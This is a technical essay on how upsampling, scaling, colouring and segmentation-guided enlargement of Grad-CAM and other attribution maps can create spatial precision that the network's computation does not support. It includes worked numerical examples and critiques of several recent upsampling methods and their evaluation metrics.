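# How postprocessing creates false localization in attribution and activation maps

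## What a heat map claims and how it is made

In machine learning, a heat map is a coloured picture laid over the input to a neural network, meant to show which parts of that input the network used to produce its output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", the heat map may be red over the dog's head and blue over the grass. Developers use heat maps to debug networks, and a doctor using a diagnostic model may see one next to the model's prediction.

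The colours in a heat map represent numbers. An *attribution map* (many papers call it a saliency map) is an array of scores, one per input element or region, showing how much each contributed to the model's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally, using a function $F$ that represents the network, an input $x$ with $n$ elements, and a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image. An attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. The definition does not specify how to measure a contribution, and methods differ in how they do it.

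An *activation map* is the grid of values that one internal unit, channel or prototype takes across the positions of an input. It shows where the unit responded, but not whether the response affected the output. Activation maps and attribution maps look alike once coloured.

### Gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest score is a slope. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the score $S_c(I)$ that a classifier gives to class $c$ for an image $I$. Close to one particular image $I_0$, this complicated function behaves roughly like a linear one:

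$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each element of $w$ is the rate at which the class score would change if one colour value of one pixel changed slightly. A colour pixel has three colour values, so Simonyan and colleagues scored the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ by the largest of the three magnitudes, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$. Even in this simple map, taking the magnitude is a postprocessing step. It discards the sign, so the map doesn't distinguish a pixel whose brightening would raise the "dog" score from one whose brightening would lower it.

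A slope can also miss a contribution altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and yet moving from the baseline $x' = 0$ to $x = 2$ changed the output by 1. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

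$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the right answer. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 calls to the network.

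Grad-CAM works inside the network instead of at its input. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, layer after layer, and each filter (or channel) produces an activation map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the activation maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer and gave each of them a single weight, the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the map's $Z$ positions:

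$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two channels, with weights 0.5 and −0.4. A position where they take the values 3 and 2 gets the score 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. A position with the values 1 and 2 gets 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because they wanted to show only evidence in favour of the class. The computation needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It produces a coarse map, with the same few cells per side as the layer it came from.

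Both methods are still in use. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, compares a new method with others, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

### One photograph, from score to picture

ResNet-50, a standard classifier, can take a photograph cropped to 224×224 pixels as input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the network, describes stages that shrink the grid from 112×112 to 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, where it has 2,048 channels. The network then averages each channel over its 49 positions and computes every class score as a weighted sum of those averages.

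This design makes Grad-CAM easy to check by hand. Since each position enters the average equally, a channel's gradient at each of the 49 positions is its weight for that class divided by 49. Before the ReLU, the 49 cells of the coarse map therefore add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant, so the map breaks the score down by position. Once the ReLU sets the negative cells to zero, the cells no longer add up to the score, but the 49 numbers still come from the network.

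A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so each number in a 7×7 map must cover a 32×32 square, or 1,024 pixels. Newer networks produce finer grids, but these are still coarser than the image. *AnchorUp* (2026) describes current vision models such as DINOv3 and CLIP as producing features on a grid 14 or 16 times coarser than the image along each side. At a factor of 16, a 224×224 image yields 196 cells, each covering 256 pixels.

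Everything between the scores and the finished picture is postprocessing. A typical sequence for Grad-CAM runs like this:

- Upsampling enlarges the coarse map to the size of the image. The usual choice is bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a distance-weighted average of the nearest cell values.
- Smoothing, if the programmer wants it, blurs the enlarged map.
- Scaling brings the values into a fixed range. Min-max scaling sends the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, sometimes after clipping has cut off the extremes.
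- Colouring looks up each value in a colour scale, often "jet", which runs from dark blue through green and yellow to dark red. The program then blends the result with the photograph.
- Thresholding, where someone wants a region or a box, keeps only the pixels above some limit. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece.

The order of scaling, colouring and enlarging varies between tools and affects the final image. The code of AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite and aerial images, scales each map separately and then enlarges it. The tutorial code in Keras' *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* colours the map before enlarging it, so interpolation blends colours instead of scores. Halfway between a dark-blue cell and a dark-red one, the interpolated image is dark purple, which is not on the jet scale, whereas a score halfway between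 the two would have been green. An older version of MONAI, a library for medical imaging, offers bilinear upsampling as a built-in function and by default maps the *lowest* value to 1 and the highest to 0.

Readers rarely see the map before postprocessing. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) print the raw Grad-CAM output beside the finished overlay and remark that the final user will nearly always see the overlay. Integrated gradients computed on pixels need no enlarging because they give every pixel its own score, but the later steps still apply.

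### Three claims a reader may take from it

Most people first read a heat map as showing that the highlighted region mattered. Taimeskhanov and colleagues likewise describe a saliency map as showing that the network used the highlighted areas for its prediction. A coarse map can support this kind of claim if the method behind it is sound and the reader takes the region to be about as large as one of the map's cells.

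Even then there is a complication, because the square under a cell is not the only part of the image that can affect it. The *receptive field* of an internal value is the part of the input that can influence it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a plain chain of layers with filter widths $k_l$ and step sizes (strides) $s_l$:

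$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Two filters of width 3 that move one pixel at a time give a receptive field of 5 pixels. If the first one moves two pixels at a time, the field grows to 7. For ResNet-50, Araujo and colleagues list a width of 483 pixels, with neighbouring cells 32 pixels apart. Their figures imply that, for a 224-pixel image, every cell of the 7×7 grid can depend on every pixel, even for cells in the corners. But Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this influence has a roughly Gaussian shape and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field. Drawing a cell over its own square is therefore a reasonable convention, although pixels outside the square can also affect the cell's value.

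A reader who sees the red stop at the edge of the dog's ear may also conclude that the network used the ear and ignored the wall behind it. This is a much stronger claim, because it depends on exactly where the red stops. Suppose two neighbouring cells have scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and their centres lie 32 pixels apart. Bilinear interpolation lowers the value by about 0.02 per pixel along the line between the centres. A contour drawn at 0.65 falls 8 pixels from the first centre, and one drawn at 0.35 falls 24 pixels from it. Changing the contour level therefore moves the apparent edge by half a cell, though the network is the same. Nothing in the coarse map determines where between the two centres the edge belongs.

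Min-max scaling preserves the ranking of pixels within a heat map, but scaling each map separately removes the common scale needed to compare the strength of evidence in two images. A map whose highest score is 12 and another whose highest score is 0.3 both end up with a pixel at 1, in the same dark red. Scaling also changes the sum of the scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which scales its maps to run from −1 to 1, points out that a viewer then usually cannot see that integrated gradients add up to the output. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) still min-max scales all its maps to between 0 and 1.

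### Three places where it can go wrong

*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three reasons why a person may find an explanation hard to understand. Any of the three may be why a heat map looks odd.

A heat map can look strange because the model uses an unexpected clue. In Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues' work on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the heat map for one retinal photograph highlighted a notch at the edge of the picture, which is not a sign of disease. They suspect that some makes of camera were used for a disproportionate share of certain cases, and that the model learned to use the notch as a clue. If they are right, the heat map accurately showed what the model relied on.

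*The attribution method distorts the model.* The zero gradient at $x = 2$ is a small example. For a larger one, Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a classifier that could not use a strip at the bottom of its input. Grad-CAM still gave parts of that strip positive scores.

*The display distorts the attribution.* Two examples are the purple between blue and red, and the edge that moves when a different contour is chosen.

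When a heat map looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors in the model, errors in the method and side effects of altering the input. Almost a decade later, *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still calls the evaluation of *faithfulness*, the degree to which a map reflects what the model actually used, an open challenge. Errors in the display are easier to check, because anyone who has kept the scores can compare them with the picture without knowing what the model did. Few evaluations make this comparison. *Attribution Upsampling should Redistribute, Not Interpolate* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard interpolation leaks attribution from one cell into the next. It also notes that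 existing metrics evaluate the whole pipeline at once, so a score mixes the quality of the method with the quality of the enlargement.

*False localization* is a display error in which postprocessing, not the model's computation, creates apparent spatial or token-level precision. It can occur whether or not the attribution method is right about the model. Drawing Grad-CAM's 49 scores as flat squares over a photograph adds no false precision even if the scores are wrong about the network, while enlarging them into a smooth red spot with a crisp outline can add a lot even if the scores are good. Scaling the scores can also create false localization. If all 49 lie between 0.50 and 0.51, the map is practically flat, but min-max scaling will still paint one cell dark red and another dark blue.

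A map's tidiness is not a reason to trust it. *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution for video models, measures how often highlighted cells have a highlighted neighbour. A fixed blob in the centre of the frame gets a perfect 1.00, although it depends on neither the input nor the model.

### New queries and reworked numbers

Two operations can make a noisy map look equally calm and have very little in common. A Gaussian blur replaces each score by an average of the scores around it. SmoothGrad, as Adebayo and colleagues define it, adds random noise $g_i$ to the input $N$ times, computes a fresh map $E$ for each noisy copy, and averages the results:

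$$E_{\mathrm{sg}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i)$$

SmoothGrad queries the model again, so it can add information about the model. The blur, bilinear enlargement, min-max scaling, clipping and colouring only rework numbers that already exist. If two networks produce the same 49 scores, these operations turn them into the same picture, however else the networks differ, so no detail finer than the 49 scores can be a finding about either network.

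Some procedures fall in between because they add information that does not come from the model. To find objects, Simonyan and colleagues took the top 5% of pixels in their gradient map as foreground samples and the bottom 30% as background samples, then used an algorithm to divide the photograph by colour. The resulting outline can follow a dog's back very closely because the dog and the lawn have different colours. The outline could be much the same even if the classifier had used only the dog's nose.

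Querying the network again also has difficulties. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tested the importance of regions directly, by covering parts of an image and measuring how the classifier's output changed. But photographs with blank patches are unusual, and the score may drop simply because the network never saw anything like them in training, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan warned about altered images in general.

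## Upsampling: from a coarse grid to pixels

To enlarge a coarse map to the size of the photograph, a program usually computes every pixel as a weighted sum of cell scores:

$$\tilde A(x) = \sum_k K(x,k)\, a_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the score of cell $k$, and the kernel $K$ sets the weights. The weights depend only on where pixel $x$ lies relative to the centres of the cells, not on the photograph or the network. They add up to 1 at each pixel, so if every cell has the same score, every pixel gets that score too.

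### Three kernels and one row of cells

Take a row of three cells with scores 0, 8 and 0, and enlarge it fourfold. Each cell becomes four pixels.

| Kernel | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Bilinear | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 5, 7, 7, 5 | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Bicubic | −0.6, −0.4, 0.7, 3.1 | 5.8, 7.7, 7.7, 5.8 | 3.1, 0.7, −0.4, −0.6 |

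Nearest-neighbour upsampling gives each pixel the score of the grid cell it lies in. The resulting blocks show how coarse the original map was.

With bilinear enlargement, a pixel in a single row that lies a fraction $t$ of the way from the centre of cell $i$ to the centre of cell $i+1$ gets

$$\tilde A = (1-t)\,a_i + t\,a_{i+1}.$$

With fourfold enlargement, $t$ takes the values 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, which produces the numbers in the table. The flat copy and the bilinear row each add up to 32 units of attribution mass. All 32 lie in the middle cell in the flat copy, while in the bilinear row 24 lie there and 8 lie in cells that scored zero.

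In two dimensions, the program interpolates along the rows and then along the columns. An isolated cell keeps three quarters of its mass in each direction, or 9/16 in all. It loses the other 44% to its neighbours, with about 9.4% going to each of the four cells that share a side with it and 1.6% to each of the four at its corners. These shares are the same for a 32-fold enlargement. Inside a flat region the loss is invisible, because each cell receives as much from its neighbours as it loses to them. The distortion appears where the scores change, which is also where a reader looks for an edge.

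Bicubic enlargement uses the four nearest cells in each direction, 16 in total. In its common form the weight of a cell at distance $d$, measured in cells, is

$$W(d) = \begin{cases} 1.5\,d^3 - 2.5\,d^2 + 1 & 0 \le d \le 1 \\ -0.5\,d^3 + 2.5\,d^2 - 4d + 2 & 1 < d < 2 \end{cases}$$

and zero beyond that. Between $d=1$ and $d=2$ the weight is negative, so part of each neighbouring cell falls below zero. Grad-CAM's ReLU has just removed every negative score, and the enlargement brings negative values back. On a signed map, a reader would take them for evidence against the class. The opposite error occurs beside a cliff: in a row 0, 0, 8, 8, 8 the enlarged values climb to about 8.6, higher than any score the network produced. *AnchorUp* describes the trade-off in the same terms: bicubic interpolation draws edges more sharply and overshoots around them, while bilinear interpolation only blurs.

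### What the kernel does to a measurement

To measure the cost of blur, one needs a network whose true attribution is known. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built one by setting every weight by hand. Their network counts the pixels of certain colours and predicts which colour covers the most area, so every pixel of those colours matters, and matters equally. They scored attribution maps by a soft version of precision,

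$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|},$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for a pixel that matters and 0 for one that doesn't. If only the middle cell of the example row matters, the flat copy has a precision of 1 and the bilinear row 24/32, or 0.75. For an isolated cell in two dimensions the figure is 0.56.

Grad-CAM found most of the relevant pixels in this test but lost precision, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to blur from resizing. It still passed their test, which required an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of at least 0.5. They also smoothed the true map to be fair to coarse methods, so the test probably understates how much resizing reduces precision.

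Changing the kernel can also change which method appears best. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, deleted pixels from an image, starting with those a map marked as least important, until the classifier changed its answer. A better map allows more pixels to be deleted before that happens. To control for chance, the study subtracted the amount that could be deleted using a map made for another image. Replacing bilinear upsampling with what the paper calls "linear" upsampling halved the effect size for the VGG-16 classifier, and all the enlarged maps then did worse than plain gradients, which need no enlarging. The paper doesn't define "linear", so we can't tell which property of the kernel caused the drop. Maps made from a layer's activity still did better than maps made from its bias terms (the constants a network adds at each layer)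 in every layer but one.

### Sharing out instead of interpolating

Buono and colleagues argue that interpolation is the wrong way to upsample these maps because it estimates the value of a smooth signal at each pixel, whereas a cell's score is an amount to be divided among the cell's pixels. Their argument fits Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 well because the values of the 49 cells, before the ReLU, are portions of the class score.

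Their set-up divides the image twice. The coarse grid divides it into cells, and cell $k$ has the pixels $N_k$ and the mass $M_k$, the sum of its flat copy. A segmentation program also divides it into segments, such as an ear or a piece of lawn, and each segment has a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for its importance to the prediction. They then set four conditions for a faithful enlargement:

- Completeness: the pixels of a cell add up to the cell's mass, $\sum_{x \in N_k} \tilde A(x) = M_k$.
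- Monotonicity: in a cell with non-negative mass, if the segment of pixel $x$ scores at least as high as the segment of pixel $y$, then $\tilde A(x) \ge \tilde A(y)$.
- Constant conditioning strength: a gap of $\Delta$ between two segment scores always changes the ratio of their weights by the same factor, $\exp(\Delta/\varepsilon)$, whether both scores are low or both are high.
- Locality: a pixel's value depends only on the mass and the segment scores within its own cell.

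Three theorems show that interpolation breaks completeness, monotonicity and locality, and a coarse row with scores 0, 8, 0 shows why. Completeness fails because the left cell has a mass of 0, but its pixels add up to 4 after bilinear interpolation. Locality fails because raising the middle score from 8 to 16 changes the left cell's pixels, although nothing inside that cell changed. The middle cell's pixels are 5, 7, 7, 5 whatever the segments are, so monotonicity fails whenever an outer pixel has a higher segment score than an inner one.

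In place of interpolation, Buono and colleagues propose an operator they call Universal Semantic-Aware Upsampling, or USU. It splits each cell's mass in proportion to a function $\varphi$ of the segment scores:

$$\tilde A(x) = M_k\, \frac{\varphi(s(x))}{\sum_{y \in N_k} \varphi(s(y))}, \qquad \varphi(s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{s - 0.5}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Suppose an edge in the photograph runs through the middle cell of the row, with two pixels in a segment that scores 0.8 and two in a segment that scores 0.5. At a temperature of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the setting in the paper's synthetic experiments, the weights differ by a factor of $e^3$, about 20, and the cell's 32 units become 15.2, 15.2, 0.8 and 0.8. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the same scores give 9.2, 9.2, 6.8 and 6.8. Both versions conserve mass, but lowering the temperature alone turns a barely visible boundary into a sharp one.

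### Even spreading passes the same conditions

Nearest-neighbour enlargement divides each cell's mass equally among its pixels. This satisfies completeness, because the shares add up to the cell's mass, and locality, because they depend on nothing outside the cell. It also satisfies monotonicity as written, which requires only that a pixel in a higher-scoring segment get at least as much as one in a lower-scoring segment. The proofs against interpolation don't cover this case, because they assume a kernel that crosses a cell's border or varies within the cell.

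Buono and colleagues also state a uniqueness theorem, which says that any operator that is proportional to the mass and satisfies completeness, monotonicity and locality must have the ratio form with a strictly increasing $\varphi$. Spreading the mass evenly is a counterexample, because it meets these conditions but fits the formula only with a constant $\varphi$. Making the monotonicity inequality strict would exclude it, but that amounts to requiring the segments to make a visible difference.

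A strict inequality wouldn't rescue the theorem either. The proof claims that locality makes the ratio between two pixels' shares independent of the other pixels in the cell, a property known in the theory of choice as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Locality doesn't imply that. It lets a share depend on every segment score in the cell. Consider the rule

$$\tilde A(x) = \frac{M_k}{|N_k|}\,\bigl(1 + s(x) - \bar s\bigr),$$

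where $|N_k|$ is the number of pixels in the cell and $\bar s$ their average segment score. The shares are positive, add up to the mass, rise strictly with the score and use only local information. With two pixels scoring 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio of their shares is 1.3 to 0.7, or 1.86. Add two more pixels that score 0.8 and the ratio between the original two becomes 2.09. So this rule meets the conditions without having the ratio form. The theorem needs the independence property as an additional assumption, and it is not obvious why a faithful heat map should have it.

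Bilinear enlargement is still open to the objection that it moves mass into cells that scored zero. But drawing each cell as a flat square already fixes that, and it places edges only on the borders between cells. The set-up also assumes that the cells' receptive fields are separate, which is doubtful for any method of this kind because in ResNet-50 they overlap almost completely.

### What the gains measure

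In the controlled test, Buono and colleagues trained small networks on 2,000 grey images, each with a circle, triangle or square in the middle. They penalized gradients outside the shape during training and treated the shape's area as the true attribution. For the convolutional network, overlap with that area (the shared area divided by the combined area) rose from 0.79 with bilinear enlargement to 0.86 with USU. Pointing accuracy, the share of maps whose highest point falls on the shape, rose from 78% to 100%. With the true outlines in place of estimated segments, the overlap reached 0.96.

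The penalty keeps attribution off the background, but it can't make the network use the whole shape. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network may recognise a square by its corners, and they trained one that reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the central objects its designers had meant it to use. Maps that fill out the shape therefore score better on the test, whether or not the network used all of it. This gives enlargement that follows outlines in the image an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. Nearest-neighbour enlargement, which conserves mass exactly, scored below bilinear on both measures, at 0.75 and 74%.

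On photographs the main measure was Infidelity. It changes the image by a random amount $I$, uses the map $A$ to predict how the output $F$ will change, and averages the squared error:

$$\mathrm{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^T A - (F(x) - F(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower is better. Buono and colleagues report it for 1,000 images from each of three datasets and for three networks, nine combinations in all. Four of them show the range:

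| Images and network | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | USU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 7.15 million | 6.91 million | 7.82 million | 114,000 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 231 million | 219 million | 248 million | 702,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B-16 | 271 million | 257 million | 289 million | 21,500 |
| CUB-200 (birds), ResNet-50 | 87.1 million | 84.6 million | 93.2 million | 15.2 million |

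USU improves on bilinear interpolation by a factor of about six to about 12,000. Buono and colleagues attribute this to conservation, because interpolation makes an error at every cell border and USU makes none. The nearest-neighbour results contradict this explanation, since that method makes no such error either, yet it does slightly worse than bilinear in all nine combinations. Buono and colleagues also tested a variant of USU that deliberately breaks completeness, and it scored about as well as USU.

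The Infidelity values are also suspiciously large. A value of 219 million means a typical error of nearly 15,000, while classifier outputs are far smaller; in Grabska-Barwińska's example, VGG-16 gives a gazelle a class score of 23.7. The change in output therefore hardly affects these values, which mostly reflect the size of $I^T A$ and so depend on the scale of the map. Multiplying every score in the map by 10 raises the Infidelity about a hundredfold. If the evaluation first scales all maps to the same maximum, a map concentrated on few pixels has a smaller sum and could get a better Infidelity for that reason alone. Elsewhere in the same paper, a comparison of seven attribution methods gives Grad-CAM on ImageNet an average bilinear Infidelity of 1,384 across the same three networks, so the scale varies within the study. USU may well be more faithful than bilinear enlargement, but this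 metric can't establish by how much.

### Where the segment scores come from

USU scores segments by hiding them, filling the gaps and running the network again. These extra runs provide information about the model that the 49 Grad-CAM scores don't contain. They also make the comparison with bilinear upsampling uneven, because USU combines Grad-CAM with a second attribution method, occlusion, and the gain may come from occlusion.

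In Soft IWMR, the variant that breaks completeness, the second method alone determines how the map's total mass is distributed among the cells. According to its formula, each cell's share depends on the segment scores and the cell's size. Two Grad-CAM maps with the same total would therefore produce the same picture, even if one peaked on the dog and the other on the lawn. Most of the pictures that Buono and colleagues use to show sharp, coherent results come from this variant.

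Buono and colleagues' program starts with large segments and divides them further only where the model's scores change, which is why they write that boundaries emerge from the model's own reasoning. But the segmentation program supplies every line along which a segment can be divided. If hiding the dog's head lowers the "dog" score and hiding the wall doesn't, the network's behaviour justifies marking the head and wall differently. The exact line between them still comes from the photograph, as it did in Simonyan and colleagues' colour-based outlines.

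*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier method, also combines attribution scores with image segments, but it starts from per-pixel scores instead of coarse ones. It computes integrated gradients once from a black baseline and once from a white one, because a black baseline gives black pixels no attribution. It segments the photograph at six scales and widens each segment by 5 pixels to include its edge. It then adds segments one at a time, choosing the one whose uncovered area has the highest average attribution.

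Summing the attributions over a region is well justified. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the attributions for "cat" were positive at some pixels and negative at others on both animals, but their sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog. The attributions therefore support the claim that the cat region counted in favour of "cat", but not the region's exact outline, because a setting determines its outermost 5 pixels.

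Kapishnikov and colleagues evaluated XRAI in two ways. One test starts with a blurred photograph, restores the regions a map ranks highest and tracks how well the classifier does. XRAI and Grad-CAM were almost level on this test. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM led by 0.760 to 0.749 when they tracked the classifier's confidence, and XRAI led by 0.728 to 0.727 when they tracked its accuracy. The other test compares the maps with the true outlines of the objects, and XRAI scored clearly higher, with an F1 score of 0.786 against 0.715. Following image edges helped XRAI match objects much more than it helped XRAI find what the classifier needed.

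The choice of segmentation program can decide whether such a method looks faithful. AttributionLab tested LIME on the same network with three segmentation programs. LIME switches segments on and off, fits a simple model to the network's responses and gives every pixel in a segment the same score. It failed the test at an F1 threshold of 0.5 with Felzenszwalb's program, which XRAI uses, and at 0.6 with Quickshift. With Segment Anything, it passed at both thresholds. The test favours good segmentation because its relevant regions are patches of a single colour.

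### Upsamplers that use the photograph

A fast-growing line of work enlarges the network's internal features instead of the finished map. Its main purpose is tasks such as segmentation, where a program must label every pixel, but *FeatUp* (2024) also recommends its features for class activation maps, the family that Grad-CAM belongs to. Its faster version builds on a joint bilateral filter:

$$\hat F[i,j] = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{(a,b)\in\Omega} F[a,b]\; k_{\text{range}}\big(G[i,j],G[a,b]\big)\; k_{\text{spatial}}\big([i,j],[a,b]\big)$$

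$F$ holds the coarse features, $G$ is the photograph, $\Omega$ is a small neighbourhood and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. The spatial factor falls with distance, as in ordinary interpolation. The range factor falls as the two places in the photograph become less alike. With bilinear interpolation, a pixel halfway between a cell with the value 8 and a cell with the value 0 gets 4. If the pixel looks like the first cell and the range factor shifts the weights to 0.95 and 0.05, the pixel gets 7.6. Its neighbour across a colour edge may have the reverse weights and get 0.4. The photograph therefore determines where the network's 8 changes to 0.

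*FeatUp* presents this as a strength. It notes that networks like ResNet-50 don't localize objects precisely because their receptive fields are large, but that the enlarged features still attach to the correct object. This is useful for cutting a dog out of a photograph, but in an explanation of ResNet-50 it creates false localization, because the map locates the object more precisely than the network does.

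A slower version, which fits a small network to a single photograph, more plausibly adds new information. It flips, pads and crops the photograph slightly, runs the original network on each copy, and searches for one fine feature map that would reproduce all the coarse ones. It also takes the pixels' colours as an input, so its edges come partly from the colours and partly from the original network's features. *FeatUp* masks the image according to the map and measures how the classifier's output changes, with lower scores being better. Bilinear enlargement scored 10.24, the fast version 9.83 and the slow version 8.84. Giving the network a larger photograph yields a truly finer grid but scored 13.66, perhaps because objects then appear at sizes that were uncommon in its training data.

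Later upsamplers rely on the photograph in different ways. *LoftUp* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains its upsampler on targets built partly from object masks, which rewards edges that follow objects. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) compares low-level features of the image with the coarse features to decide how to mix the coarse ones. *AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) works on the features of any vision network without retraining, so its rule for sharpening can't contain anything specific to the network under study. *Upsample Anything* (2025) relies on the photograph most. It fits its kernels to reconstruct the photograph's colours, then applies the same kernels to the features.

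There is a case for using these methods even in explanation. Many of them learn to predict the features that the same network would produce from a larger image, so their output is an informed guess about the network. *AnchorUp* shows what this guess adds, because it keeps a bilinear enlargement and learns only a correction to it. The correction is nearly flat inside objects and concentrated on their contours, and according to the paper, the added detail "has to come from the image". The guess is also not always better than interpolation. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, a simple classifier trained on the enlarged features reached an average score of 56.8 with bilinear interpolation, 56.1 with *FeatUp*, 56.6 with *JAFAR* and 56.8 with *AnyUp*. This is a fair test for labelling pixels, but it doesn't test whether a sharper map is right about one decision by one network. A guess based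 on typical images would mislead if the network relied on something other than the object's outline.

### Moving the photograph under the grid

Running the network again on a shifted photograph can also reveal detail smaller than a cell. Suppose that a cell covers pixels 5 to 8 and scores 8. After the photograph shifts by two pixels, the same cell covers what used to be pixels 3 to 6 and scores 0. If each pixel's importance is non-negative and moves with the photograph, the first score must have come from pixels 7 and 8.

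Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues, in *Augmented Grad-CAM*, did this with 100 maps per photograph, one from the original and 99 from copies that they rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 10 pixels. They assumed that each coarse map $g_l$ is a reduced version of one unknown fine map $h$, after the same rotation and shift $A_l$, and searched for the $h$ that fits best:

$$\min_h\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{100} \lVert D A_l h - g_l \rVert^2 + \text{a penalty on uneven maps}$$

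$D$ is the reduction to the coarse grid. The detail in $h$ depends on how the network responded to each copy, unlike the edges of a bilateral filter. However, the penalty also biases $h$ toward flat areas with clear edges, and Morbidelli and colleagues chose its strength by hand on five images.

The method assumes that there is a single fine map to recover, which may not be true. According to Morbidelli and colleagues, the copies are informative because the network doesn't respond to a rotated photograph with an exactly rotated map. But part of that difference may be a real change in what the network relies on, in which case the copies don't share one fine map.

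On the ImageNet localization task, which asks for the right label and a box around the object, the method modestly reduced the error of the top prediction, from 59.1% with one Grad-CAM map to 57.3%. Taking the highest value at each pixel across the 100 bilinear enlargements gave half of that improvement, while averaging them raised the error slightly, to 59.6%. These figures measure how well the maps locate objects, so they are only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Morbidelli and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier of defects on silicon wafers, whose Grad-CAM maps had 12×12 cells. On a wafer with two scratches, a single map highlighted only one, and no choice of kernel could have recovered the other from it, but the map from the rotated copies highlighted both.

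## Whether a coarse cell stands for the pixels beneath it

Laying an enlarged map over a photograph assumes that each cell describes the pixels at the same relative position. This is true only if the cell's value depends mainly on those pixels and its score reflects what the network did with that cell. No interpolation kernel can guarantee either condition.

Convolutional filters move across the image in order, so the grid keeps the photograph's layout. Luo and colleagues found that a cell depends most on the pixels near the middle of its receptive field. But that field can cover the whole image, both in ResNet-50 and in other networks. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average receptive field is 100% of the image in most of the networks it reviewed. The smallest average was about 70%, for the classifier VGG-19.

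They also note that swapping the rows and columns of the grid inside a network would break the match between cells and pixels. If the later layers only take the average or maximum over positions, the predictions would stay the same, but the heat maps would highlight the wrong places. Ordinary networks don't make this swap, but the example shows that a network's accuracy is not evidence that the overlay is in the right place.

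### One weight for a whole activation map

A cell's Grad-CAM score can also differ from its effect on the class score, because Grad-CAM multiplies each activation map by a single number, the average of the map's gradients. Suppose a channel has two cells, each with the value 2, and the class score is 3 times the first cell's value minus the second's. The gradients are 3 and −1, so their average is 1. Grad-CAM therefore gives both cells a score of 2, although the first raised the class score by 6 and the second lowered it by 2.

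Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed to skip the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

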